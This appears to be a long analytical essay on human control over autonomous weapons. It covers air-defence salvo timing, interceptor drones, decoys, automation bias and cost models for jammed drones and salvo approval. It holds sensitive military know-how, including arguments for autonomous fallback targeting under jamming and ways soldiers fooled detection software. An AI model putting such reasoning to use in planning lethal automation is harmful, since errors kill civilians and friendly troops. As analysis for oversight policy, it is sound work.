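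Iran's attacks on Israel were large enough to test how much time a salvo leaves for a human decision. In April 2024, by the Israeli military's count, Iran launched about 170 drones, more than 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. The drones took hours to arrive, so Israel and its partners knew about the attack long before most of it reached them. Israel reported intercepting 99% of the weapons. In October 2024, Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles and no drones, and dozens got through. During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran fired more than 500 ballistic missiles, and Israel said it intercepted about 86% of them. In the 2026 war, Iran fired at Gulf states as well as Israel, so Patriot crews in several countries had to make the same kind of decision.

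The 99% figure includes drones and cruise missiles, which are slower and easier to shoot down, while the 86% figure covers only ballistic missiles. Israel also leaves some missiles alone if they are going to land where they can do little harm, and it has to ration its best interceptors. The fall from 99% to 86% therefore doesn't show that people had too little time.

We also can't tell from the rates who approved the shots. Bode and Watts note that Arrow, Israel's main defence against long-range ballistic missiles, can operate automatically in certain circumstances, but the time available doesn't seem to require it. Suppose tracking and the interceptor's flight take half of the 12 minutes. One operator could then judge 36 missiles at 10 seconds each, and five operators could judge 180. A national air defence command can find five operators much more easily than a destroyer can find twelve.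 The command still has to divide the missiles among its batteries so that two crews don't fire at one missile and none at another, and software does this much better than people coordinating by telephone.

### Drone raids leave more time than the numbers suggest

Russia's drone raids on Ukraine often involve more than 200 aircraft in a night. On August 22, 2026, the Ukrainian Air Force counted 217 drones and several missiles, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia targets Kyiv and Odesa oblasts with Iskander missiles* (2026). Ukraine also launches drone raids on Russia, and ABC News' *Ukraine fires 1,336 drones into Russia in one of war's largest attacks* (2026) gives Moscow's count for one night in November. That count may include only the drones Russia shot down, so we can't use it to calculate what share got through.

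The drones in these big raids are slow and spread out. If 217 drones arrive over eight hours, that is an average of one every 2 minutes and 13 seconds across a whole country. Real raids are less even, but if forty drones reached one city within ten minutes, that would still average one every 15 seconds, and a single operator who needed 10 seconds for each could approve shots at all of them.

The results also suggest that slow approval isn't the main problem. Ukraine's Air Force said it downed 215 of the 236 drones Russia launched in one raid, or 91%, according to Radio Svoboda, the Ukrainian service of Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty. Seventeen drones hit 13 places, and wreckage from downed drones fell on nine others. Even if jamming accounts for some of the 215, defenders who rely heavily on machine-gun crews and human pilots stopped most of the raid.

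The few missiles mixed in with the drones are more of a worry. In another raid, Russia sent two missiles with 267 drones, Radio Svoboda reports. After a third, Radio Svoboda's *Повітряні сили звітують про збиття 187 дронів і 5 балістичних ракет РФ* listed 187 downed drones and five downed ballistic missiles, with hits in 28 places. Operators who have spent hours on drones, with many minutes to deal with each, may suddenly have to notice a missile that leaves them three. It would make sense to assign separate crews to the missiles, and perhaps to put only those crews' weapons in automatic mode.

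### Interceptor drones that steer themselves

A Patriot missile costs millions, too much to spend on a $50,000 drone, so Ukraine increasingly uses small interceptor drones that ram their targets or explode beside them. Flying one by video takes far longer than approving a shot. At 80 m/s, an interceptor would take about 4 minutes to travel 20 km, and with launch and final approach the pilot might be busy for 8. In the 18 minutes from the table, the pilot could attempt two interceptions, while a commander who only had to approve targets could handle about a hundred.

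The final approach is also difficult. An interceptor at 80 m/s chasing a 50 m/s drone from behind gains 30 m every second, so the pilot has about 17 seconds for the last 500 m. Meeting the drone head-on leaves less than 4 seconds. Russia's jet-powered Shaheds are faster. If one flies at 120 m/s, the same interceptor can't catch it from behind, and in a head-on approach the last 500 m take 2.5 seconds. A signal delay of a fifth of a second then means the two aircraft are 40 m closer than the pilot thinks.

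Software on the interceptor can avoid that delay by using the same kind of terminal guidance as an FPV drone attacking a truck. A target is easier to pick out against a clear sky than against a tree line, although clouds and darkness make it harder to see. Self-guidance also helps against the jammers that some Shaheds now carry. Merops, an American interceptor system that NATO began moving to Poland and Romania in late 2025, can reportedly close on a drone by itself when jamming cuts its communications.

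Ukraine stops a smaller share of jet-powered Shaheds than of other drones. Pilots' reaction times may be one reason, but an interceptor that is too slow will miss a jet-powered drone whether a person or software steers it.

A person usually picks a particular drone from a radar picture and sends the interceptor after it, so the interceptor is only semi-autonomous even if software flies it the whole way. Against slow drones, time pressure doesn't require interceptors that select their own targets. Pilots are in short supply, but automating the flight addresses that while a person still chooses the targets.

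Requiring an officer's approval can also keep interceptors from hitting friendly drones. Ukraine launches thousands of its own long-range drones a month, and some must cross the airspace where its interceptors operate. The officer may know that a friendly drone is due on a certain route at a certain time, which a camera image of a small winged aircraft wouldn't show.

### Why automatic fire has been acceptable in defence

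Even critics of autonomous weapons have often made an exception for air defence. Bode and Watts cite a 2020 document in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty on such weapons, judged that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to operate within meaningful human control. It reasoned that both systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, fire at munitions instead of people, and allow a person to override them. American policy also exempts many supervised defences from the senior review that the Department of Defense requires for other autonomous weapons.

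The military argument for autonomy is based on speed. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who later became a leading writer on autonomous weapons, wrote in a letter to Armed Forces Journal (*Appropriate autonomy*, 2010) that Patriot and Aegis have automatic modes because a salvo can exceed people's capacity to respond. He suggested that the United States might accept full autonomy in defence but still require a person to authorize each target of an offensive weapon.

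Software can identify a missile diving at a ship more easily than a truck on a road, because harmless aircraft rarely fly at that speed and on that course. The defenders also know what they are protecting and can switch the weapon off when the raid ends. If they hold fire and the missile is real, people on board may die.

Some of these advantages have been shrinking. According to the US Navy, the current version of Phalanx can also engage helicopters and small, fast boats, which usually have people in them. Bode and Watts quote the Russian exporter of a newer naval gun, the AK-630M-2, advertising it for use against "open enemy manpower" on shore. The argument that such guns fire only at munitions doesn't apply to these targets, even if the gun and its automatic mode are unchanged.

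Friendly aircraft are a bigger problem. Montgomery cites a Pentagon advisory board's finding that in the first 30 days of the 2003 Iraq war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software mistook one in 10,000 of those flights for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside the nine real missiles, so almost a third of the "missiles" it identified would be friendly aircraft. Over an empty ocean, the same error rate would produce hardly any false alarms.

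According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the Army sent the batteries to Iraq expecting heavy missile attacks that would require them to operate with considerable autonomy. Few missiles came, so the crews took on the risks of automatic fire for little benefit.

Civilian aircraft raise the same problem, and having people decide doesn't automatically solve it. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook Iran Air Flight 655 for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, Work (2021), a former US deputy secretary of defense, blames overload, since the commanders were dealing with several threats at once near a commercial air route. He thinks software that combined the ship's data better might have prevented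 the mistake. That is plausible, but it is an argument for helping the crew identify aircraft, not for letting the ship fire on its own.

Work also points out that Patriot and Aegis can revert quickly to human control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are in the defended airspace. A crew can use that option between salvos, when it has minutes to identify what is flying nearby. Attackers can make this harder by sending a few drones or missiles every hour, which gives the crew a reason to leave the weapon in automatic mode all night.

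## What does a force lose when no human can intervene?

A unit that sends out a drone with no antenna, or a crew that leaves its guns in automatic mode all night, gives up the chance to change its mind. That matters little when the target is a fuel depot that has stood in the same place for forty years, but more when an apparent tank may be an inflatable decoy, a truck may be civilian, or a patrol may be friendly. Apart from any legal problem, attacking any of these by mistake wastes a weapon, and some such mistakes kill the force's own soldiers.

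### Decoys and camouflage cause opposite errors

Software can be very good at finding tanks camouflaged as bushes and still mistake an inflatable decoy for a real tank.

CSIS's claim that recognition software counters both is plausible for camouflage. Software examines every frame equally closely at any hour. The Avengers team in Ukraine's defense ministry, which builds software to analyze drone footage, concentrates on what tired people miss most, such as small objects in blurry video. The team tests its models on images kept out of the training data. For a particular Russian tank, these include images of the tank in other colors, under camouflage, in bushes and behind an anti-drone net.

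But all of those examples are real tanks, so they mainly show how many hidden tanks the software misses. The team would have to include inflatable tanks to measure how often the software mistakes them for real ones. Finding out whether it spots tanks better than people do would also require showing soldiers the same pictures, and CSIS reports no such comparison.

A good inflatable tank looks almost the same as a real one to an ordinary camera, so more training may not help much, but a different sensor might. The infrared camera on Skydio's X10D drone lets an operator see whether a vehicle has been running recently, although the enemy can put a heater inside a decoy. Watching for longer also helps, because real howitzers leave tracks, receive ammunition and move after firing. An analyst who has watched a field for three days may know that the "howitzer" there has never moved. An attack drone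 that reaches the field for the first time doesn't have that information, so it may strike the decoy unless someone has programmed it not to.

People fall for decoys too. In 2022, Ukrainian officials said that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. Presumably people chose those targets and had more time to decide than an FPV pilot gets.

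Even a mediocre human check can be worth having. Suppose the enemy has 10 howitzers and 20 decoys that the software can't tell apart. Attacking everything takes 30 drones, or three per real howitzer. If a person rejects half of the decoys and mistakenly rejects one real howitzer, the force uses 19 drones on nine howitzers, or 2.1 each. The check saves about $440 per howitzer if the drones cost $500 each, which may not justify an analyst's time, but it saves almost $900,000 per howitzer if the force is using million-dollar missiles.

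Fog and heavy snow blind both pilots and software, so the useful decision is to turn back. Designers can program this in advance by having the drone abort when no detection scores high enough.

### Noticing that the enemy has adapted

In 2022, the Avengers team trained its first models on footage from fixed cameras beside Ukrainian roads. The models became much less useful when Russian forces withdrew from the north and stopped driving along those roads. The team had to start again with drone footage, in which vehicles appeared at new angles and sizes. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), explains more generally that developers train this kind of software instead of programming it, and that nobody can reliably predict what it will do in conditions unlike its training.

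An enemy can create such conditions on purpose. Paul Scharre describes a test by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Engineers spent several days training a robot to detect Marines, then parked it in a traffic circle and challenged eight Marines to reach it undetected. All eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 m, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The story is several years old, and current software might well spot the box. But developers can only train software for tricks they have thought of, whereas a guard watching the robot's video would have known at once that something was odd.

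People can still correct the software between flights. If Russian crews start covering their trucks with a pattern that the software can't recognize, the Ukrainians can learn this from a few failed attacks and retrain the model. According to CSIS, when a new type of drone appears, the team behind Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects aircraft by sound, needs about a week to collect enough recordings for retraining. If retraining a drone's vision took as long, a unit that launched 50 drones a day would launch 350 before it received the retrained model.

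The week starts only when someone notices the problem, and a drone without a link sends back no video that could reveal it. Its unit may never learn whether it hit a truck, a decoy or a tree. A reconnaissance drone can film the result, but then the unit needs a working link to that drone. A force that flies all its drones without links therefore loses its best source of information about its own mistakes.

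### What a pilot sees only in the last seconds

Recognition software can sort objects by type, but this doesn't establish whom they belong to or what they are doing. CSIS lists the types that the Ukrainian system ZIR can identify, which include civilian cars and minivans as well as tanks and artillery. If no person confirmed ZIR's targets, someone would have to decide before launch whether minivans were permitted targets. Allowing strikes on them would kill civilians, but many soldiers also drive minivans and would be spared if they were excluded.

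Scenes also change after the pilot has chosen a target, and some details become visible only then. With the camera from the earlier example, a person 500 m away is about four pixels tall and one pixel wide, so a pilot who locks on to a truck from there may not know that a family is sitting beside it. At 100 m, five seconds before impact, a person is about 19 pixels tall, which is probably enough to tell an adult from a child. A pilot with a fibre-optic cable has nearly all of that time to turn the drone away, and a pilot with a two-second delay has about three seconds. If the link failed at lock-on, the pilot can neither see the family nor turn the drone away.

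Pilots have little time to make the difficult decision of whether to abort an attack, and there seem to be no public counts of how often they do. Videos of strikes are a poor guide because units have little reason to publish attacks they called off.

Surrender is even harder to plan for before launch. Near Bakhmut in May 2023, a Russian soldier signaled with his hands to a Ukrainian drone above his trench. The Ukrainian crew stopped attacking, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to their lines. A network that recognized infantry would have detected him just as easily whether he was raising his hands or holding a rifle. Developers could train one to recognize raised hands, but soldiers would then raise their hands whenever they heard a drone, and the software would have to judge whether they were really surrendering.

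Retired Lieutenant General Ross Coffman described a cruder weapon to Task & Purpose, one that fires automatically when its sensor detects movement. He said that America's adversaries want such weapons. A soldier who stands up to surrender to one makes himself a target. A force that uses them loses the chance to take prisoners, who are a source of intelligence, and gives enemy soldiers a reason to keep fighting.

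### A soldier's case for judgment

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Ramos (2026) draws on his own mistake to argue for human judgment. In August 2009, his Ranger platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorized them to fire. They hit the wrong position and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his eyesight.

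Ramos thinks AI might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it make the decision. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in orderly airspace, where there is little to confuse them. But on a city street in wartime, a child crouching by the road could be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb. He argues that soldiers judge such a scene from behavior and context, while AI only compares pixels with patterns it has learned.

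One objection is that Ramos did use his judgment, and he shot the wrong people. He says he had air support, radios and elite troops. More time doesn't always prevent such mistakes either. In Kabul in August 2021, American drone crews followed a white car for about eight hours before a strike on it killed ten civilians, seven of them children. An Air Force inquiry found that the video had shown a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but that only someone looking for a child would have noticed.

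People can also overrule a machine that is right. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner in 1988, and that the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. The Navy's inquiry made the narrower finding that Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing while members of the crew reported that it was descending.

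Ramos's remark about computing and judging describes how software works, but a wounded Ranger would care more about how often the software is wrong. Ramos gives no error rates for software or for platoon leaders. His example of the child by the roadside would be a hard case for a soldier too. His argument is strongest when he limits it to close combat on the ground, because developers can't collect training images of every strange thing people do there.

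His story also suggests that a human check is most useful when the person checking has separate information. The intercepts, the snipers and the machine gunners seemed to confirm one another, but everyone already expected the enemy, and the snipers and gunners may have been looking at the same men. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and ten are wrong. An officer with separate information, such as the location of every friendly patrol, might catch eight of the ten, while an officer who sees only the software's picture labeled "hostile" might catch one.

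### When approval is only a formality

At a congressional hearing in Washington on September 16, 2026, witnesses said that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). According to Lenta.ru's summary of the version in Defense News, the article concludes that what matters is whether the person deciding has enough time, information and authority to make a meaningful choice.

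The hearing's official page, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university ethics center. They were not a neutral sample of opinion. In June, Human Rights Watch (2026) had already called for an immediate moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. Still, the three conditions are sensible, and a force can check each of them.

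Kahn and colleagues report that a cell of 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Pentagon's targeting software Maven, performed about as well as a cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. If 20 people working without sleep had to cover the 2,000 targets that US forces struck in the first 96 hours against Iran, each target would get just under one hour of one person's work. The older cell could have given each target 96 hours. No public source gives the number of people who checked those targets, and the older cell presumably spent much of its time copying information between systems. But even if the software eliminated all that copying, it could still leave too little time for the work that only a person can do.

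In NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*, Mike Rogers, who chairs the House Armed Services Committee, says Congress lacks the detail to know whether a person always approves strikes. The article also reports that American officials thought US forces had probably played a role in a strike on an Iranian girls' school, which killed more than 170 civilians according to local authorities. An outsider would need the approval records to know whether software picked the school and whether an officer approved the strike without looking.

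Early reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that searched databases for suspected combatants in Gaza, said officers had only seconds to check each name. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong, and that the results reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept. If so, the most important human decision was the choice of that level, made long before any officer looked at a name. A commander who lowers the required score from 90% to 70% may add thousands of people to the list, and the officers who check it can't undo that in the time they have.

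The loss of human authority is harder to measure. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, warns that deliberation shrinks when a force measures its success by the speed and scale of targeting. An officer who refuses one target in ten then looks slow, even if every refusal was correct.

### How readily people accept a machine's advice

Psychologists call the habit of accepting a machine's advice too readily *automation bias*. It includes acting on bad advice and failing to act because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite mistake, rejecting good advice because it comes from a machine, is *algorithm aversion*. The Vincennes crew may have made this mistake.

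In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemy combatants and civilians in a simulation and decide whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. Participants still reversed most of the decisions it disagreed with, and their performance fell substantially.

Suppose someone makes 100 identifications and gets 70 right. A robot disagrees at random with 50 of them, and the person switches to the robot's answer on 30 of those. About 21 of the 30 were right and become wrong, while about 9 were wrong and become right, so the score falls from 70 to about 58. The robot's random disagreements added no information, and the person would have scored higher without them.

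Soldiers may be less likely to trust an algorithm too much. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 West Point cadets a target identification task, followed by advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst and a chance to change their answer. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries who had done the same task. The cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. Kahn and colleagues credit military education and exposure to AI but say they can't prove it. The cadets were also volunteers from a group of 529 invited by the course director, and they completed the survey in a median of 12 minutes without the danger of combat.

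Other experiments support this. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the task and a reason to hurry. In all four that found no automation bias, experts did tasks close to their real work. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions, military participants often questioned whether a robot adviser understood morality, and none reported following it blindly. But people seldom report following advice blindly, so the cadets' changed answers are better evidence.

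Training therefore seems to help, but better software may undo some of the benefit. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research which found that people make more of these errors when the automation is always highly accurate than when its accuracy varies. An officer who has approved 500 correct targets in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

Long shifts make this worse. In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer step around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour. Watching a dial is duller than watching a battlefield, but an operator supervising an automatic weapon on a quiet night has a similar job. A 12-minute survey can't measure how well a cadet would do in the sixth hour of a shift.

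A force can test whether its officers catch wrong targets by adding known wrong ones to the approval queue and counting how many they refuse. Airports already test security staff this way, by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If officers approve nearly all the false targets, the approval step adds delay but catches few errors, and the force should give them better information or fewer targets to check.

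### What people can settle before launch

Whether a human contribution needs live control depends mostly on when the relevant information becomes available. The table applies to a weapon that attacks targets on land.

| Human contribution | What prior control and testing can do | When live control is still necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting decoys | Watch the site beforehand; test the software on decoys as well as hidden vehicles | When the weapon must search for targets that nobody has watched |
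| Noticing that the enemy has adapted | Retrain and retest between missions | Not on every flight, but some flights must send back video |
| Sparing friendly troops | Keep the weapon out of areas they may enter | When the front line is moving or the two sides are mixed together |
| Sparing civilians | Choose areas and target types with few civilians nearby | When civilians can arrive after launch |
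| Accepting surrender | Forbid attacks on people | Whenever the weapon may attack people |

Testing helps only if the test conditions resemble those of the battle. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026), an article on AI-enabled targeting and the laws of war, argues that armed forces need to assess whether these systems are fit for purpose in the conditions where they use them. For a drone, that means testing in the current season, against the enemy's latest camouflage and with the cheap camera it will carry. A test from last summer is a poor guide to how the drone will perform over a snowy field in January.

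Limits on area also become less reliable the longer the weapon flies. Someone walking at 1.4 m/s covers 35 m in the 25 seconds between an FPV drone's lock-on at 500 m and impact, and about 2 km in the 24 minutes that a Molniya takes to fly 40 km. To be sure that nobody can walk up to the target after the last human decision, a commander has to know that the area within that distance is empty. A reconnaissance drone can check the FPV drone's circle in one look, but the Molniya's covers almost 13 square kilometers, and in a town nobody can be sure that an area that large is empty.

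## When does human control cost capability, and when does it add to it?

When people call human control and military capability substitutes, they may mean either that more control makes a force weaker, or that people and machines replace each other, so that a person contributes less as the software improves. People often switch between these two claims when arguing about autonomous weapons, but either can be true when the other is false.

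Let h be the amount of human control, m the quality of the machine's work, and C the force's capability, meaning what it achieves against the enemy minus the harm from its mistakes. Control reduces capability if ∂C/∂h < 0, meaning that slightly more control with the same machine lowers C. People and machines are substitutes if ∂²C/∂h∂m < 0, meaning that the effect of additional control on capability falls as the machine improves. That effect may still be positive as it falls, so a negative cross-derivative doesn't establish that control reduces capability.

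The table uses invented numbers for two tasks, a search and a defense against a missile salvo. In the search, 100 trucks are hidden, and a person with a separate source of information finds half of the trucks the software misses. In the salvo, twelve of the slower missiles from the earlier example arrive together, leaving 60 seconds for decisions. An operator who must approve each shot needs 10 seconds per missile with a basic display, and 6 seconds with one that puts the relevant information in one place.

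| Task and machine | Without the person | With the person | What the person adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, older software | 60 trucks found | 80 | +20 |
| Search, better software | 90 trucks found | 95 | +5 |
| Salvo, basic display | 12 missiles engaged | 6 | −6 |
| Salvo, better display | 12 missiles engaged | 10 | −2 |

In the search, people and machines are substitutes, because better software cuts the person's contribution from 20 trucks to 5. That contribution is still positive, so control adds to capability. In the salvo, control reduces capability with either display, but by less with the better one. The cross-derivative is therefore positive even though ∂C/∂h is negative.

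Milgrom and Roberts (1994), in *Complementarities and Systems*, an essay on Japanese companies, call activities complements if doing more of one raises the return to doing more of another. Their definition also covers yes-or-no choices, such as whether an operator must approve a shot. It is symmetric, so if a better display raises the return to requiring approval, requiring approval raises the return to a better display. The better display saves four missiles for a crew that must approve its shots, but it is worth nothing to a gun that fires by itself. A navy that insists on approval therefore has more reason to buy good displays than one that doesn't.

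Researchers who study people working with AI use "complementarity" in yet another sense, to mean that the team does better than either the person or the AI alone (*Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, 2026). The search with the older software meets this definition, since the team finds 80 trucks, the software 60 and the person 50, even though the person and the software partly replace each other. The same paper cites a proof that no team can meet the definition if one partner is at least as good as the other in every kind of situation.

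### Do better machines make people less useful?

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, calculate how much a person influences what a weapon attacks. In their model, a machine labels each object as a target or not, and an operator with separate information decides whether to engage it. The operator's share of the outcome is

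H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

where Z is whether the weapon engages, Y is the machine's label, and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the label always predicts what the operator will do, no uncertainty remains once the label is known, and the share is zero. If the label predicts nothing, the share is 1.

The share falls as the machine gets better at telling targets from other objects. It drops below 20% once the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the operator's, and is close to zero at three times. The model assumes a perfectly rational operator who knows exactly how good the machine is. It also ignores time, so it gives the same share whether the operator must approve a shot or only has a chance to veto it, even though these are very different jobs in a salvo.

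However, an operator can have a large share of the influence without adding to capability. An operator who tossed a coin for every target would score 1 and ruin the results. Douer and Meyer do show that a force can't count on an operator having much effect just because the rules give the operator the final decision.

Goldfarb and Lindsay's *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020) appears to reach the opposite conclusion. They split a decision into prediction, which fills in missing information, and judgment, which determines what matters and how much. AI makes prediction easier, which raises demand for the judgment that goes with it, as a lower price for bread raises demand for butter. They therefore expect AI to make human judgment more valuable in war. In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), they add that war often lacks the good data and clear judgment that AI needs.

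The two arguments mostly concern different human tasks. Better software can take over prediction, such as deciding whether a shape under a tree is a tank, but before any software can choose a sensible threshold, someone has to judge how many destroyed tanks would justify hitting one ambulance. Douer and Meyer's own results fit this distinction. When operator and designer weigh mistakes so differently that their thresholds for attacking differ more than tenfold, the operator's share rises to 40 or 50%, even with a machine three times as sensitive.

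Goldfarb and Lindsay point out that if people can specify a judgment precisely in advance, one decision can cover many cases. Their argument therefore doesn't show that a person should approve each attack, and the person whose judgment matters most may be a staff officer who wrote the rules a month ago. They expect automation to work well when the goal is clear and data are plentiful, but warn of targeting errors when the goal is clear and the data are poor. Missile defence over an empty ocean is closer to the first case than a drone hunting trucks in a town.

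A mathematical model in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) finds that a human-AI team can outperform both the human alone and the AI alone only when the AI's ability falls within a limited range. Below that range, the AI's advice does more harm than good because people misuse it, and above it, the AI does better alone. The range narrows as the human's and the AI's information overlap more, because people treat the AI's agreement as independent confirmation when both are relying on the same facts. A team may fall outside the range if the officer sees only what the software sees, but may still be well inside it if the officer also knows where every friendly patrol is.

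### A jammed drone in invented numbers

The following example uses a drone that attacks vehicles, with invented numbers, to show how jamming changes the value of control. Hitting a right target gains 1 point, and hitting a wrong target loses c points. If c is 2, the commander would give up two hits on right targets to avoid one hit on a wrong one.

Under live control, while the link lasts, the pilot hits a right target on 50% of flights and a wrong one on 2%. If the link fails, the drone is lost and hits nothing. With p as the chance that the link lasts until impact, each flight is worth

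p(0.5 − 0.02c)

A fully autonomous drone needs no link. It hits a right target on 40% of flights and a wrong one on 10%, so each flight is worth

0.4 − 0.10c

The two are equal when p = (0.4 − 0.10c) / (0.5 − 0.02c). If the link is more reliable than that, live control is worth more.

| Cost of a wrong hit (c) | Live control if the link always lasts | Full autonomy | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
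| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |

If mistakes do no harm (c = 0), the pilot is worth keeping only when at least 80% of flights keep their link. This might be the case in an evacuated area where the only wrong targets are decoys, since the calculation already counts a drone spent on a decoy as a flight without a good hit. At c = 2, the pilot is worth keeping if the link lasts on at least 43% of flights. At c = 4, the autonomous drone's mistakes cancel out its successes, and above that the force would do better not to launch it. Live control still has a net benefit until c reaches 25.

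At c = 2, live control is worth 0.23 per flight if the link lasts half the time (p = 0.5), so replacing autonomy with a pilot adds 0.03. If stronger jamming cuts p to 0.3, live control is worth only 0.14, and using a pilot instead of autonomy loses 0.06, even though neither the pilot nor the software has changed. The army could then give up the pilot, but it could also buy a better antenna to improve the link.

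Better software moves the threshold the other way. If retraining halves the autonomous drone's wrong hits to 5%, its value at c = 2 rises from 0.20 to 0.30, and live control needs a link that lasts on 65% of flights to match it. A real unit would need measured error rates for its pilots and its software to find its place in the table.

Prior control doesn't depend on the link. Suppose a commander confines the autonomous drone to an area with few civilians. The drone finds fewer targets there, so its good hits fall from 40% to 35%, but its wrong hits fall from 10% to 4%. At c = 2, its value rises from 0.20 to 0.27. The restriction reduces capability only if c is below about 0.83, however bad the jamming is.

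Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to deploy autonomous systems and then limit what they can do to satisfy requirements for human control. But a restricted drone is more useful than an unrestricted one to a commander who cares about avoiding wrong hits. Their objection is stronger against a rule that requires a live link everywhere, because that rule would make the drone nearly useless under heavy jamming.

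### Choosing the target before the link fails

A force can also combine the two, with a person choosing the target while the link works and the machine finishing the attack. Let q be the chance that the person can choose before the link fails. Each flight is then worth

q(0.4 − 0.02c)

This gives the drone the autonomous version's rate of good hits, and the pilot's lower rate of wrong ones. With c = 2, p = 0.3 and q = 0.9, the three arrangements compare as follows:

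| Arrangement | Calculation | Value per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Live control to impact | 0.3 × 0.46 | 0.14 |
| Full autonomy | 0.4 − 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Person chooses, machine finishes | 0.9 × 0.36 | 0.32 |

The mixed arrangement performs far better than the others because it needs the link only when a person's decision matters most. Jamming forces the army to automate only the last part of the flight, though comparing just the first two rows would suggest that it forces the army to take people out of the decision.

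Using the pilot's 2% rate of wrong hits for the mixed arrangement is a little generous, since a pilot who has lost the link can't turn the drone away from a family that comes into view. But the mixed arrangement still does better than full autonomy until its rate of wrong hits reaches about 9%, close to the autonomous drone's 10%.

It depends much more on q, and full autonomy is worth more once q falls below about 0.56. The value of q is 1 for a fixed target such as a fuel depot and high for a truck with only a small jammer, but it may be close to zero for a moving vehicle 50 km behind the front.

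The same example shows why the cross-derivative is a poor guide to whether to keep a person. The software adds 0.20 to a force with no pilot and about 0.19 to a force with one, so people and machines very slightly replace each other. If jamming cuts p to 0.2 and q stays at 0.9, the software adds 0.23 to the force with a pilot, so people and machines reinforce each other. Yet having a person choose the target adds 0.12 to an autonomous drone in both cases.

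Designers could also let the drone select its own target whenever the pilot can't choose one in time. This fallback raises the value per flight only from 0.32 to 0.34 when q = 0.9, but from 0.18 to 0.28 when q = 0.5. A force that sets c below 4 will therefore be most tempted to add the fallback where jamming is worst, which is where the "human chooses" rule will often not apply. With c above 4, the fallback lowers the drone's value, so the force should have the drone abort instead.

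### Approving a salvo instead of a missile

Suppose that eleven of the twelve contacts in the salvo are missiles and one is a friendly helicopter. The crew again has 60 seconds and needs 10 for each decision. Each intercepted missile counts as 1 and the loss of the helicopter as c. We assume that every shot hits and that the crew recognizes the helicopter if they check it.

An operator who must approve each target can judge six contacts. On average 5.5 of these are missiles, so the ship scores 5.5 and the other missiles get through. One order covering the whole salvo lets the ship engage everything, for a score of 11 − c. Approving the whole salvo scores higher than approving each target if c is below 5.5.

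After giving the order, the operator still has time to check five contacts, provided that the ship holds fire on those five until the operator has checked them. If the operator picks them at random, the helicopter is among them five times in twelve, which raises the score to 11 − 0.58c. If the software flags the doubtful contacts and the helicopter is one of them, the score is 11 whatever the value of c.

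At c = 6, the order alone scores 5, the order with random checks scores 7.5, and the order with checks guided by the software scores 11. The software's warnings add nothing if nobody looks at them. Milgrom and Roberts draw a similar lesson from companies that copied single Japanese practices without the other practices that made them work. A navy that adds a human veto without giving the operator the time and information to use it can expect similar results.

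*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple rule for how many of a software agent's actions people should review. If errors don't spread, they should review every action when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, and otherwise review none. If errors spread, reviewing only some actions may be best. In one of the paper's examples, harm is a third of the review cost, and people should review about a fifth of the actions.

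The harm from reviewing each target changes during a salvo. The crew has time to review the first six of the slower missiles without letting any through. Reviewing a seventh means letting a missile through, a harm of 1. If each contact has a one-in-twelve chance of being friendly and c is 2, the expected harm from an unreviewed shot is only 0.17. The crew should therefore approve targets one by one while it can keep up, and switch to approval by salvo when it can't.

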